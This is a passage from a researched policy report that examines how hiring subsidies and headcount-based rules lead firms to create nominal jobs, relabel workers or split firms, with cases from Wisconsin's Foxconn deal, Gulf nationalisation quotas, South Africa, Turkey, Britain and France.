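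A credit open to any new hire would give employers more reason to replace workers, because they could collect it for each replacement. Neumark and Grijalva (2017), in *The Employment Effects of State Hiring Credits*, studied credits that American states offered, many of them during the Great Recession. Some of these credits increased hiring far more than employment, the pattern that churning would produce in statewide figures. Many had no detectable effect on job growth. Those that did raise it included credits for hiring the unemployed and credits that states could claw back.

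### Empowerment zones

Hiring subsidies can also be targeted by location. In 1993 Congress created empowerment zones, poor districts where employers could claim a credit of 20% of the first $15,000 of annual wages, up to $3,000 a year, for each employee who both lived and worked in the zone. Zone residents aged 18 to 39 also qualified for the Work Opportunity credit. An employer could claim both credits for the same employee on different wages, for up to $4,200 in the first year (40% of the first $6,000 and 20% of the next $9,000). *JCT Underscores Remaining Tax Extenders*, a briefing from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, lists the zone incentives among the tax breaks that Congress had yet to extend when the Work Opportunity credit lapsed.

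The zone credit covered existing employees as well as new ones. A bakery with 20 staff who lived in the zone could claim $60,000 a year without hiring anybody. If the credit led it to hire one more, the government would pay $63,000 a year for one added job. The residence rule also created an odd incentive, since an employer lost up to $3,000 a year if an employee got a raise and left the zone for a better neighbourhood.

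The most favourable evidence comes from *Assessing the Incidence and Efficiency of a Prominent Place Based Policy* (Busso, Gregory and Kline, 2013), which compared the first urban zones with rejected applicants and districts that became zones later. Jobs in the zones grew by roughly 12–21% relative to the comparison districts, and local residents who worked there earned more. Rents and population did not rise much, so the gains seem to have gone to the people the policy was meant to help. The researchers judged the policy's efficiency costs modest.

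A positive effect of that size is compatible with a high windfall share. Suppose the credit by itself raised employment among eligible residents by 15%, a generous assumption. Then 100 of every 115 subsidised jobs would have existed anyway, so the windfall share is 87% and each added job costs $23,000 a year. Busso and his co-authors instead measure how much value the policy destroys by distorting what firms and workers do. If a zone employer receives money for an existing job and passes it on as higher wages, they count it as a transfer, not a loss.

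The assumption is generous because the study measures the combined effect of the credit and federal grants. Each of the main urban zones received up to $100 million in grants for training, childcare and other services.

Other researchers found smaller effects. Hanson (2009) suspected that the government had chosen areas that were about to improve anyway. To correct for this, he used the fact that areas whose member of Congress sat on the House tax-writing committee were more likely to be selected, for reasons that had little to do with their economic prospects. He then found no effect on residents' employment, though property values rose. Hanson and Rohlin (2013) found that similar and neighbouring areas lost jobs and businesses after a zone opened nearby, which suggests that some of the growth inside the zones had simply moved there. If a shop moves into a zone to get the credit, a study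 comparing the zone with the area next to it can count the shop's jobs twice, as a gain in one and a loss in the other. Neumark and Young (2019) re-examined state and federal programmes and concluded that most had done little for employment or poverty.

The disagreement is partly about which districts make a fair comparison, and every choice has a possible flaw. Rejected applicants also wanted a zone but may have had weaker plans than the winners. Adjacent districts resemble the winners in most other ways but may lose business to them.

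### California paid for people hired years earlier

California ran its own enterprise zones from the 1980s, with a more generous credit. An employer could claim 50% of a qualifying worker's wages in the first year and 40% in the second, falling to 10% in the fifth, on pay up to 1.5 times the minimum wage. When the state minimum was $8 an hour, the five-year total for one full-time worker could exceed $37,000.

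To claim the credit, the employer needed a voucher from the local zone office confirming that the worker had qualified on the day of hiring. Anyone living in a designated low-income neighbourhood qualified, whatever their own circumstances. The employer could obtain the voucher long afterwards and amend its old tax returns, so a firm that hired a warehouse worker in 2006 could learn about the credit from a consultant in 2009 and claim for all the years in between. Consultants searched old payrolls for eligible workers in return for a share of the refund, much as promoters later did with the Employee Retention Credit. These late claims were also windfalls, even when they were truthful.

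Neumark and Kolko (2010) compared the California zones with similar nearby areas outside them and found no effect on employment. In 2013 the legislature closed the programme to new hires from 2014 and replaced its hiring credit with one that pays only if the firm's total full-time workforce in California exceeds a baseline. The employer also has to request the credit soon after the hire. The growth test rules out a refund for just replacing a worker who has left, and because it covers the whole state, a firm can't pass it by moving staff from Fresno to a zone in Los Angeles.

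Employers have claimed very little of the new credit. Its conditions may have excluded firms that would have created the jobs anyway, or they may have made the credit too much trouble for firms that would have responded to it. A subsidy that leads a firm to cut five jobs instead of ten saves five jobs, but a rule that pays only for growth would give that firm nothing.

### Why the French credit of 2009 worked

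On 4 December 2008, during a recession, the French government announced that firms with fewer than ten employees would pay lower social security contributions for low-wage workers hired from that day until the end of 2009. The reduction was largest at the minimum wage, where it removed most of the contributions employers still owed, and fell to zero at 1.6 times the minimum wage.

*The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon, 2019) compared firms just under the credit's limit of ten employees with slightly larger ones. Over the following year, employment grew a little under one percentage point faster at the smaller firms, and wages did not change. As with the Employee Retention Credit, firms could not shrink to qualify, because eligibility depended on headcount from before the credit was announced.

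The three economists then built a model of the labour market, fitted it to these results and simulated other versions of the credit. They found that its success depended on its being unexpected, temporary and limited to jobs where pay could not easily adjust. An employer who expects a credit next spring has a reason to put off hiring until then. A temporary credit gives employers a reason to hire during the recession, while they can still get it. If pay is free to rise, workers may capture part of the subsidy as higher wages, which leaves employers with less reason to create jobs. That was unlikely for minimum-wage workers in a recession. The economists estimate that a permanent credit with flexible wages would have cost much more per job.

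The French credit also avoided the obstacles that Jain and her co-authors found in Wisconsin, though the French study does not test this. Eligibility depended on the firm's size and the wage on offer, both of which the employer knew before meeting any candidates. In a firm with eight employees, the person who hires is often also the one who pays the bills. Employers did not need to ask candidates about food aid or a prison record, so they avoided offending them and had little risk of being sued.

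Results elsewhere in Europe are mixed. A German subsidy for hiring older workers increased hiring among only some of them, and an Italian subsidy for apprentices had no effect because firms wanted a roughly fixed number of apprentices whatever they cost. The Work Opportunity credit is neither a surprise nor temporary. Employers have had nearly thirty years to get used to it, and they told Congress in the October 2026 letter that they expect it to be renewed each time it lapses.

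## Do firms create jobs in name only to reach a target?

Some firms do. Staff at Foxconn's Wisconsin site told a reporter that the company hired students and graduates in late 2019 and gave them nothing to do. Labour inspectors in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia keep finding citizens who work for a company only on paper. In South Africa, more than 400 employers have been in dispute with the tax authority over whether students on training courses were their employees. In each country, the money a firm received or the number of foreigners it could employ depended on its headcount. Nobody has measured what share of the counted jobs exist only in name, because officials publish only the cases they catch.

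### Foxconn's December hires

In November 2017 Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles the iPhone, signed a contract with the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation, a state agency. The company promised 13,000 jobs and a $10 billion factory for large display screens. In return the state offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits over 15 years, or about $219,000 per job.

The contract set a minimum and a maximum number of jobs for each year. For 2018 Foxconn needed 260 full-time jobs to earn any credit and 1,040 to earn the full $9.5 million for job creation. In January 2019 it told the agency that it had created 178 and would not make a claim, as Bloomberg Law reported.

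If the credit rose in proportion to the number of jobs, reaching the minimum of 260 would have earned the firm about $2.4 million, or $29,000 for each of the 82 missing jobs. Dividing the full $9.5 million by 82 gives about $116,000 per job, which is too high because the $9.5 million was the reward for 1,040 jobs. Reaching the minimum also mattered for a separate, larger set of capital investment credits.

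The minimum for 2019 was 520 employees. The agency counted employees only at the end of the year and compared their annualized pay with a minimum salary. A person who started in December on $30,000 a year, roughly the lowest salary that counted, would cost Foxconn about $2,500 in wages by the day of the count.

*The 8th Wonder of the World* (Dzieza, 2020) draws on interviews with 19 employees, all anonymous, and thousands of pages of public records. It reports that by October 2019 Foxconn was behind on its hiring target, and an executive began holding a meeting every morning to tell each group how many people to hire, "even if they didn't need them", as one employee put it. One programme signed up students from nearby colleges, who would count towards the target as long as they swiped into a Foxconn building. Another took on recent graduates, many of them foreigners who needed an employer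 to sponsor their visas. By December there were so many recruits that the company sat them at folding card tables, where they did schoolwork and watched cooking videos.

Foxconn's application listed 580 employees at the end of 2019. Nearly 70% had started in their current positions in the last quarter, 246 of them in December, according to BizTimes reporter Arthur Thomas's figures, cited in Urban Milwaukee's *Foxconn Squeezes Evers*. At $2,500 each, a month's pay for those 246 would come to about $615,000, while Dzieza puts the subsidies at stake in the tens of millions. Foxconn began laying people off in January, and in June an employee involved in recruiting estimated that the workforce had roughly halved since its peak.

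Foxconn gave a different account in a letter to the agency, quoted by Wisconsin Public Radio. Vice chairman Jay Lee wrote that the company directly employed 600 people in Wisconsin, of whom more than 550 qualified, and that it had "built a strong foundation" for the project. Foxconn did not answer Dzieza's requests for comment. Several employees independently described having no work, and the layoffs began in January, before the pandemic had reached Wisconsin's employers. This is stronger evidence than the burst of hiring in December, which does not prove anything by itself because a company opening a site may recruit quickly. The pandemic may explain some of the later departures.

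The state accepted only 281 of the jobs. Foxconn fell short because many of the others paid too little or began too late for the person to receive a pay cheque in 2019. If some of the 281 also had no work to do, a check of pay and dates would not have revealed it. As far as the public record shows, this was lawful avoidance. Foxconn gave people real contracts and real pay, and its contract with the state did not oblige it to keep them after the count. The lawyer Matt Flynn, who had run for governor as an opponent of the deal, told Murphy (2020) that the company could dismiss them in the spring and still collect the subsidy. Joel Brennan, the state's secretary of administration, called the year-end count "one of the real weaknesses of the contract".

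Even 520 accepted jobs would probably not have earned Foxconn the credits. The agency refused them in October 2020, partly because Foxconn was not building the type of factory it had promised. The company had also invested a little over $200 million when it needed about $300 million, according to *WEDC Denies Tax Credits to Foxconn* (Kenneally, 2020). Wisconsin had some protection because it had tied the credits to benchmarks (Fortune, 2022). The benchmarks did not protect the money that state and local governments had already spent, which was at least $400 million by Dzieza's count and went mostly to land and infrastructure.

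In April 2021 Wisconsin and Foxconn replaced their contract with one worth up to $80 million, or about $69,000 for each of the 1,163 jobs it requires by 2024. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau found in *Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2022) that the state agency that checks Foxconn's claims had followed the rules when it accepted 768 jobs for 2021.

| Year | Minimum for any credit | Jobs the state accepted |
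|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 260 | 113 in an audit (Foxconn reported 178) |
| 2019 | 520 | 281 (Foxconn reported more than 550) |
| 2020 | 481 | 579 |
| 2021 | 747 | 768 |
| 2023 | 1,042 | 1,114 |

The new contract still has a threshold. Foxconn received the full $8.6 million for 2021 with 21 jobs to spare, and with 746 jobs it would have received nothing. A company with plenty of real work also has reason to bring a few hires forward to meet a minimum, so finishing just above it is not evidence of padding. The auditors assessed how the agency verified its numbers, not what the employees did, so their reports do not settle whether any jobs were padding. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Audit* shows that the auditors objected in an earlier report to another way of reaching the total. They said that Foxconn should not earn credits for work outside Wisconsin. Its 2019 list had included 36 people who worked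 in other states.

The largest annual sum in the new contract, up to $29.1 million, was for 2020, which had already ended when the two sides signed. The money may have had merits as a way out of the old deal, but it could not have created any jobs in 2020. Foxconn says it now makes data servers and microinverters in Wisconsin and remains "committed to Wisconsin". By late 2024 the state had awarded the company more than $52 million, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *With 1,114 Employees, Foxconn Earns $9 Million in Tax Credits* (2024).

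### Quotas for national workers

Governments can also use fines and permits to reward headcount. In the UAE, where foreigners hold most private-sector jobs, a firm with 50 or more staff has had to raise the Emirati share of its skilled posts by one percentage point every six months. A firm that misses the target pays a monthly fine for each unfilled post, according to Ahmed's *MoHRE warns UAE firms ahead of Emiratisation deadline*. In 2026 the fine was 10,000 dirhams a month per post, or about $33,000 a year. Registering one more Emirati therefore saves a firm that is one short 10,000 dirhams a month, which has the same effect as a subsidy of that amount.

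The labour ministry calls creating jobs in name only "fake Emiratisation". According to a ministry statement (MoHRE, 2025), the firm obtains a work permit for a citizen and signs a contract that has all the formal elements but lacks the essentials of a real employment relationship, in order to get round the quota or collect support it is not entitled to. The ministry tests whether the wage and the work are real and whether the employer actually directs the employee.

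Since January 2026 the minimum salary for an Emirati in the private sector has been Dh6,000 a month, and from July anyone paid less no longer counts towards the target (EY, 2026). This rule stops firms from meeting the quota with token wages. But the monthly fine is Dh10,000, so a firm that pays an Emirati the minimum to stay at home still saves up to Dh4,000 a month, before pension contributions. If it pays the wage only on paper, it saves more. In the nominal-job condition, *s* is the fine the firm avoids and *k* is the idle employee's wage.

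*For a commission of 3,500 dirhams* (Al Hammadi, 2026), an Arabic newspaper report, describes brokers who approach job seekers, especially women, and offer to register them in sham jobs at private firms. The brokers collect Dh3,500 for each person, and the contract shows a salary of Dh6,000, exactly the new minimum. A lawyer in the report says investigators look beyond the contract and check whether the employee comes to the workplace and what tasks they do there.

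Penalties can be heavy. Khaleej Times' *UAE* reports that in 2024 a company was fined Dh10 million, or about Dh88,500 a post, for appointing 113 citizens to fictitious roles. On 2026 figures, a fine of that size would cancel about 22 months of savings for a firm that paid idle staff the full minimum wage, and about nine months for one that paid them nothing. A firm that expects to go undetected for longer might still take the risk.

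The UAE ministry detected 405 cases of fake Emiratisation in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it detected 377, at 266 firms, through field inspections and digital monitoring (Al Amir 2026, *UAE cracks down on 377 fake Emiratisation cases*). The ministry describes the practice as limited. More than 190,000 Emiratis were working in the private sector by mid-2026 (Ata 2026, *Record milestone*), so the cases detected in that half-year amount to about two for every thousand of them.

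This figure counts only the posts that inspectors found in six months, so it is not the rate of sham employment. An idle employee with a proper contract, a monthly salary and a reason to keep quiet is hard to find. Cases fell from 405 to 377 over a year in which the number of Emiratis in private jobs grew by a quarter, from 152,000, so cases per employee fell more steeply than the number of cases. Firms may be complying better, or brokers may have become better at making sham jobs look genuine.

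Official percentages for the whole of 2025 also disagree. Khalil (2026), in *UAE cracks down on fake Emiratisation*, reports a 34.5% fall in violations, with 358 fewer companies caught, which implies about 1,040 companies in 2024 and 680 in 2025. Ata, in *UAE conducts 695,000 inspections as fake Emiratisation cases drop 62%*, reports a 62% fall for the same year. The two figures may count different things, such as companies and individual posts. The ministry also has a stake in how many sham posts are found, since it announced that about 95% of covered firms had met their targets in the first half of 2026, and undetected sham posts would raise that figure.

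Saudi Arabia's programme, Nitaqat, grades firms by the share of Saudis they employ and gives those with better grades easier access to visas for foreign workers. A firm may therefore gain easier access to these visas by listing a Saudi who does no work. EY's *Saudi Arabia intensifies labor compliance inspections* (2026) reports that the labour ministry announced its first-quarter inspection results on 13 May 2026. Gulf News' *Inspection teams conducted around 250,000 field visits to private firms* reports that officials examined about 91,000 suspected cases and found 13,509 violations linked to invalid employment relationships. Officials removed the workers involved from the firms' Nitaqat totals, cancelled more than 7,200 visas and referred the workers to a state fund that would help them find proper jobs.

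About 15% of the suspected cases turned out to be violations. As with the IRS examinations, officials had picked cases that looked doubtful, so this share does not apply to all Saudi employees. Fragomen (2026), an immigration law firm, reports 168,000 labour violations of all kinds for the same quarter. Saudi officials found about 36 times as many cases in three months as Emirati officials found in six, but the ratio does not show which country's firms cheat more, because the Saudi private sector employs far more citizens and the two ministries search in different ways.

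Singapore caps how many foreigners on lower- and mid-skilled permits a firm may employ, and the cap rises with the number of locals on the payroll. In services the limit is 35% of the workforce, or roughly one such foreigner for every two locals. Officials count locals from their employers' contributions to the national pension fund. The Ministry of Manpower has prosecuted employers who made contributions for Singaporeans who did no work for them, sometimes relatives or friends who lent their names. From July 2024 a local had to earn at least S$1,600 a month to count in full. Contributions on that wage came to S$592 for someone aged 55 or under. An employer who never paid the wage could therefore, in principle, add two phantom locals for S$1,184 a month, plus whatever they charged for their names, and gain room for one more foreigner. This is fraud because the employer has to declare the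 locals as employees.

### Students as employees in South Africa

In 2014 South Africa introduced the Employment Tax Incentive to encourage firms to hire people aged 18 to 29. An employer can deduct the incentive from the income tax it withholds from its staff and passes on to the state, for up to two years per worker. When the scheme began, the incentive was worth up to R1,000 a month during a worker's first year, so a firm with 500 eligible workers in their first year could keep as much as R6 million over that year.

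Some employers signed fixed-term contracts with students who then spent their time in training. Whether the students had jobs depends on what the law means by "employee" and "work". In July 2021 the South African Revenue Service (SARS) ruled that students in one proposed training programme were not employees (Khaki, 2021, *SARS Binding Private Ruling confirms concerns*). A private ruling applies only to the taxpayer that asked for it, but around the same time SARS began issuing extra tax assessments to employers that had already claimed.

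Parliament had amended the incentive in 2018 after a court judgment on labour brokers, agencies that supply workers to other firms. It amended the law again in 2022 to address the training schemes, according to Chong (2025), in *Taxpayer TAT*. These changes applied to future claims and left disputes over old ones unresolved. In December 2022 SARS chose a tyre manufacturer's appeal as a test case, and 408 other employers agreed to suspend their disputes and accept its outcome, Webber Wentzel's *Taxpayer TAT* reports.

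The test case has moved slowly. The Tax Court refused to let SARS amend its statement of its case, and in 2025 it had still not heard the main arguments. In March 2023 another employer, with more than R20 million at stake, had asked to take part, arguing that its workers had done a particular kind of work that the test case would not cover. SARS refused that May, and more than two years later the Tax Court of South Africa (2025) also refused and put the employer's appeal on hold. According to the judge, the issues common to all the appeals were whether the fixed-term contracts created valid employment and whether the training amounted to "work" and "remuneration". By March 2026 the test case was in court, and in *Sars steps up on ETI abuse* (2026) Tax Consulting SA welcomed a shift from rewriting the law to enforcing it.

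The judgment includes a remark that, if SARS is right, the employer claimed the incentive fraudulently. The test case does not have to settle whether there was fraud, because an employer can misread the law without committing fraud, as some did with the Employee Retention Credit. If the employers win, these arrangements will count as lawful avoidance of the kind the 2022 amendment was meant to stop.

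The dispute does not provide an error rate for the incentive as a whole, because a court has yet to decide whether the employers were wrong. The schemes could also make the incentive look more effective than it was, since a study that relied on payroll tax records would count each disputed student as a young person in work. The finance minister has cited a 2018 evaluation that found the incentive had a small positive impact on its goals, and BusinessTech's *SARS is coming after one group of employers in South Africa* (2026) mentions modest gains, particularly at smaller firms.

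### Useless work that counts as work

American courts faced a similar question about what counts as work in the dispute over featherbedding, the practice of making employers pay for labour they do not need. Unions wanted the nominal jobs, and private employers paid for them without a subsidy. The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 barred unions from making employers pay "for services which are not performed or not to be performed".

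Newspapers of the time often received advertisements as ready-made moulds, from which they could cast a printing plate directly. Their contracts with the typographers' union nevertheless required their own printers to set the same advertisements in type. Someone proofread this type, which the trade called "bogus", and the newspaper usually melted it down without printing from it.

In *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. NLRB* (1953), the Supreme Court held that the practice was legal. The majority found that Congress had banned payment only for work that was not done, and the printers had done the work, even though nobody wanted it. The Court left unions and employers to bargain over whether the work was worth doing. Dissenting justices thought this defeated the purpose of the ban.

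The ruling shows that a condition such as "the employee must perform work" excludes little. An inspector can check whether a printer set the type, but to identify the job as nominal, the inspector must also judge that the type was useless. A subsidy office would have the same difficulty with an employee whose only task is to monitor an AI system that does not need monitoring.

A companion case, *NLRB v. Gamble Enterprises* (1953), shows how one union adapted to the ban. Before 1947 a theatre in Akron, Ohio, had paid local musicians for standing by while touring bands performed. After Congress outlawed such payments, the musicians' union demanded that the theatre hire a local orchestra to play at some of its shows, although the theatre did not want one. The Court found this demand lawful too, because the musicians were offering to play.

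## Do firms relabel workers or split up to qualify?

An inspector can sometimes expose a nominal job by asking what the employee does all day, but that test fails when a firm has only relabelled a real job. Employers have relabelled on a large scale where it was easy to do. When Turkey subsidised new registered jobs in poor provinces, much of the growth seems to have come from employers registering people who already worked for them. In Britain, organisers spread agency workers over more than 18,000 tiny companies to collect reliefs meant for small businesses. French tax returns for 2018 show more than twice as many firms with 49 employees as with 50, but payroll records show no such gap, so most of those firms had changed the headcount they reported, not their actual staffing.

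### Putting existing workers on the books

In the early 2000s, about one in three urban workers in Turkey and three in four rural ones had no social security registration. Registering a worker was expensive because contributions alone came to 36.5–42% of gross pay. From January 2004, Law 5084 covered the contributions and income tax due on a minimum-wage worker in low-income provinces, in full inside industrial zones and at 80% elsewhere. Existing firms could claim only for staff above their August 2003 headcount, while firms that started in October 2003 or later could claim for all their staff.

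*Do Employment Subsidies Work?* (Betcherman, Daysal and Pagés, 2007) measures the effect of a subsidy law on registered employment using difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in provinces without the subsidy from the change over the same period in 15 newly covered provinces. If registered jobs grow by 12% in the covered provinces and 4% in the others, the estimated effect is eight percentage points. This estimate is right only if the two groups would have grown alike without the subsidy, so the paper repeats the comparison with three groups: provinces that never got a subsidy, provinces that got one the following year, and provinces whose employment had previously followed the same trend. The law raised registered employment by 5–13%.

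These figures count a tailor who has worked for the same employer for five years as a new job on the day the employer registers her. To estimate how common this was, Betcherman and colleagues looked at electricity use, which tends to rise with economic activity. It did not rise in the subsidised provinces relative to the others, which suggests that most of the growth came from registering existing workers. The test is weak because it has only one year of data after the law began, and a few more tailors or waiters use little power. Household surveys would have settled the question, but the available ones did not identify the province.

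Registering an existing worker differs from other kinds of relabelling because the new label is true and replaces an unlawful arrangement. The worker gains health cover and a pension, and anyone who moves from an informal job to a more productive formal one may also earn more. Whether these gains justify the subsidy depends on its cost. The first law paid an average of 152 lira per subsidised job per month, and the economists estimate that 47–78% of those registered jobs would have existed anyway. Each additional registered job therefore cost 286–678 lira a month, compared with 548 lira to employ a minimum-wage worker. If most of these additional registrations were of existing workers, the cost per new job was even higher. The government also takes on the new members' health and pension costs, and the economists suspect that there are cheaper ways to extend basic cover.

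A second law, from May 2005, covered 13 more provinces and set stricter conditions. Firms needed at least 30 employees, and existing firms also had to have grown by 20%. Qualifying firms received three times the subsidy for each additional worker, up to a limit. The windfall share fell to 23–44%, and an additional registered job cost 329–449 lira a month, although the payment per claim was higher. These results cover only the law's first eight months.

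The 30-employee minimum may also have closed a loophole. Under the first law, an employer with 40 staff could claim nothing, but if it moved its 15 cleaners and canteen workers to a new company, that company could claim for all 15. Both laws banned this, though the economists doubted that officials could enforce the ban. Under the first law, the number of registered workplaces rose by 2.5–4.1% relative to provinces that never had a subsidy. The evidence of a rise under the second law is mixed. Either less splitting or less help for real start-ups could explain the difference.

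India ties its hiring incentives to the provident fund, the compulsory retirement savings scheme for formal employees. From 2016 the government paid part, and later all, of the employer's contribution for new low-paid members for three years. Officials later found that employers had falsely claimed the subsidy for many people who had already been in formal jobs. Turkish employers who registered informal workers, by contrast, were usually telling the truth.

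The current Indian scheme covers jobs created between August 2025 and July 2027. It pays employers up to 3,000 rupees a month for each additional employee for two years, or four in manufacturing. Firms with fewer than 50 employees must add at least two people to their baseline, and larger firms at least five. The new staff must stay for six months. New members get their account number through a face scan linked to their national identity record, which makes it hard to enrol one person twice, but the scan cannot show whether that person was already working for the firm off the books.

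### One workforce, thousands of employers

British recruitment agencies often pay temporary staff through an umbrella company, which employs the worker on paper and handles the tax. From about 2016, some agencies began using mini-umbrella companies instead, which employ only a few people each, while the work itself stayed the same. Hundreds of thousands of people have worked under this model, according to the First-tier Tribunal's *Elphysic Limited & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), a ruling on four such companies that served as a test case for thousands more. Tax Journal, citing a BBC investigation, says these workers included supply teachers and Covid testers.

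The money came from two reliefs for small businesses. The Employment Allowance lets an employer deduct a fixed sum each year from its National Insurance, a payroll tax. The accountancy firm BGM's *The rise of mini umbrella company fraud* gives the sum as £5,000. Suppose 1,000 temporary workers each generate £1,500 a year in employer's National Insurance. A single employer would owe £1.5 million and could deduct only £5,000. If the workers were split among 250 companies, with four in each, every company would owe £6,000 and deduct £5,000, so the total bill would fall to £250,000.

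The other relief, the VAT flat-rate scheme, was open to businesses with a turnover of up to £150,000. A business in the scheme charges customers the standard 20% but pays HMRC a lower percentage of its total receipts, including the VAT. At an illustrative rate of 12%, a company with sales of £100,000 collects £20,000 in VAT, pays £14,400 (12% of £120,000) and keeps £5,600. A large labour supplier would have to pay HMRC nearly all of the £20,000, because it buys little on which it could reclaim VAT.

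Setting up an employer cost far less than it brought in. People in Britain answered Facebook advertisements and lent their names as first directors. One woman said she received £80 for each of 24 companies. Within weeks, a director in the Philippines took over. 585 companies shared one address in Long Eaton, near Nottingham. One of the four companies in the test case took in £93,351 from customers over about 22 months and spent £78,870 on its employees. Its bank account ended at zero. The tribunal found that the companies could not make a profit without the two reliefs.

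Some of the people involved had legal advice. A barrister wrote in 2016 that there was a "reasonably good case" for the reliefs if the companies really were unconnected. Another warned in 2020 that companies that could profit only through the reliefs would lack commercial credibility. The tribunal concluded that the organisers controlled the companies and must have known that they were not entitled to the reliefs.

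HMRC did not need to prove fraud to refuse the Employment Allowance. The law denies it to any employer that qualifies through arrangements with a main purpose of obtaining it, so the companies could not have kept it by arguing that the scheme was avoidance rather than fraud. The First-tier Tribunal ruled against HMRC's cancellation of the companies' VAT registrations because the directors had not known of the fraud. The Upper Tribunal reversed that part of the decision in *Elphysic Limited & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), holding that the directors' knowledge did not matter. Otherwise an organiser could have protected a scheme by appointing directors who knew nothing about it.

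HMRC, which was a party to the case, estimated the tax lost at over £260 million, or about £14,000 for each of some 18,000 companies. The whole practice may be larger, since the BBC found that organisers had created as many as 48,000 such companies in five years, according to the tax website Ross Martin. The GLAA, Britain's labour-abuse regulator, reports in its briefing *Mini Umbrella Companies* (2025) that some agencies it licenses have used such companies.

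HMRC has increasingly turned to the businesses above mini-umbrella companies in the supply chain, because penalties don't deter a company with no money, and an agency with clients and a reputation is much harder to close overnight than a company with four employees. HMRC's guidance for agencies and their clients, *Mini umbrella company fraud*, reports that it has deregistered tens of thousands of mini-umbrella companies and refused VAT refunds to other businesses in the chain that knew, or should have known, of the fraud. ICAEW's *Review supply chains for mini umbrella companies, says HMRC* (2025) reports that HMRC began writing to agencies in September 2025 to ask them to remove such companies. Draft legislation published that July would make agencies responsible for income tax and National Insurance deducted through umbrella companies from April 2026.

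### Forty-nine employees in France

A French firm that reaches 50 employees has to share profits with them and hold elections for a works council, which represents staff. It may also lose some small-business exemptions. To see whether firms react to such limits, economists count the firms of each size. Normally the count declines smoothly, with slightly fewer firms at 50 employees than at 49. Bunching is an excess of firms just below a limit, usually with a gap above it. In the 2018 tax returns, 1,213 firms reported 49 employees and 537 reported 50.

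If the firms bunched just below the size limit are refusing to hire, the limit does a lot of damage. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen's *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* uses a model that assumes this, and estimates the loss from the rules at below 1% of GDP if wages can adjust and above 5% if they cannot fall.

A second source of headcount data can show whether an excess of firms at one size is real or misreported. Suppose the number of firms at neighbouring sizes implies that 900 firms should have 49 workers, but tax returns show 1,200 and payroll records show 950. Then 50 of the 300 extra firms really have stopped at 49, and the other 250 have misreported their headcount.

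Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, made this comparison for 2002–2015. Employers must declare every employee for social security and face fines for errors, so the economists used those records to rebuild the headcount that the tax form asks for. The pile at 49 disappeared in the rebuilt figures. The share of firms that reported too few employees on the tax form jumped from about 50% to 70% when their true size reached 50. Firms just above the threshold were especially likely to leave out exactly enough employees to report 49, such as one for a firm with 50 or two for a firm with 51.

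The two counts rarely match exactly at any size, so errors in the payroll records might have blurred a real pile. But such errors would work in both directions, so some firms that really had 49 employees would appear in the payroll records with 48, as if they had overstated their size by one. Askenazy and his co-authors found no cluster of such firms.

Firms risked little by declaring 49 employees, because the number did not affect their tax bill. Unions could look up the declared size online, but only the employer had the records to calculate full-time equivalents, the measure the law used for the duties. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account of the research, shows that the share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when the true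 size did.

Workers who challenged an employer's count could wait a long time for a ruling. In one case about profit-sharing for 2005, the works council's auditor put the workforce in November 2004 at 50.31 and the employer's auditor at 49.98. The highest civil court settled the dispute in the workers' favour in 2017.

The 50-employee threshold still holds back some firms, but the effect does not show up at 49 employees. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif ?*, used payroll-based data for 2015–2022. On logarithmic scales, the number of firms falls with size in an almost straight line. They fitted this line without firms of 30–70 employees, whose numbers the threshold might have distorted, and compared it with the actual counts. On average, there were about 4,370 more firms with 30–49 employees than expected. If all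 of them had crossed the threshold, France would have had 15% more firms with 50 or more employees in 2018.

That is an upper estimate of the limit's effect, since something else may contribute to the bend in the line. Mikayelyan et al. call the effects modest, and growth figures also suggest this. Of firms with 46–49 employees in 2015, 39% had reached 50 three years later, while 48% of those with 56–59 had reached 60. Askenazy et al. also found that firms that understated their size later grew about as fast as those that did not, though the two groups had different histories.

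The gap in the tax returns has narrowed. For every 100 firms declaring 48 or 49 employees, 39 declared 50 or 51 in 2016 and 52 did in 2022. Since 2020 the duties have applied only after a firm has stayed above the limit for five years in a row, which may have made managers less anxious about the tax form. Official agencies have also sent firms their payroll-based headcount since 2018. The excess of firms with 30–49 employees did not shrink after the reform.

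### What a headcount leaves out

The French payroll records are better than the tax returns, but they list agency workers under the agency rather than the factory where they work. The labour code counts these workers towards the factory's size, so a factory with 45 employees and ten agency workers who stay all year can be legally over the limit while the records show 45.

Mikayelyan and her co-authors looked for other ways around the limit. They found no sign that firms near 50 employees set up more subsidiaries, bought more machines or took on more apprentices, who are not counted. They had no suitable data on subcontracting, but they cite Perraudin and others (2013), who found that French industrial firms used subcontractors to stay under the limits while expanding between 1984 and 2003.

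Firms may avoid setting up subsidiaries because French courts can treat related companies as one unit and add up their staff. The effect of such a rule depends on how officials define "related". The British mini-umbrella companies had different owners on paper, so checking share ownership would not have linked them. HMRC won by showing that the same organisers controlled them.

Now take an invented company with 100 employees and 20 contractors, all in one country, that counts only the people on its own payroll.

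| What the company does | Employees on its payroll | People in the country doing its work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 120 |
| Takes the 20 contractors onto its payroll | 120 | 120 |
| Moves 30 employees to an agency or sister company, in the same jobs | 70 | 120 |
| Replaces 30 employees with staff abroad | 70 | 90 |

A subsidy for each added employee would pay for 20 new jobs when the contractors join the payroll, even though nobody new has started work. A rule against cutting staff would penalise the company equally for using an agency and for moving the work abroad, although 30 people lose their jobs only in the second case.

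## Which AI-era proposals would pay firms to employ people?

The best-known American proposals for paying firms to keep employing people alongside AI do not base payments on headcount alone. OpenAI wants incentives linked to wages. Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on the economy, would refund firms up to half the first-year wages of workers they move into new jobs. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would give grants to employers that agree with the Department of Labor on targets for their workers. Other bills would pay firms for training, or tax AI companies and spend the money on public jobs. None had become law by late October 2026, when Congress was still weighing how to respond to AI layoffs, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

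### Paying firms to keep or move staff

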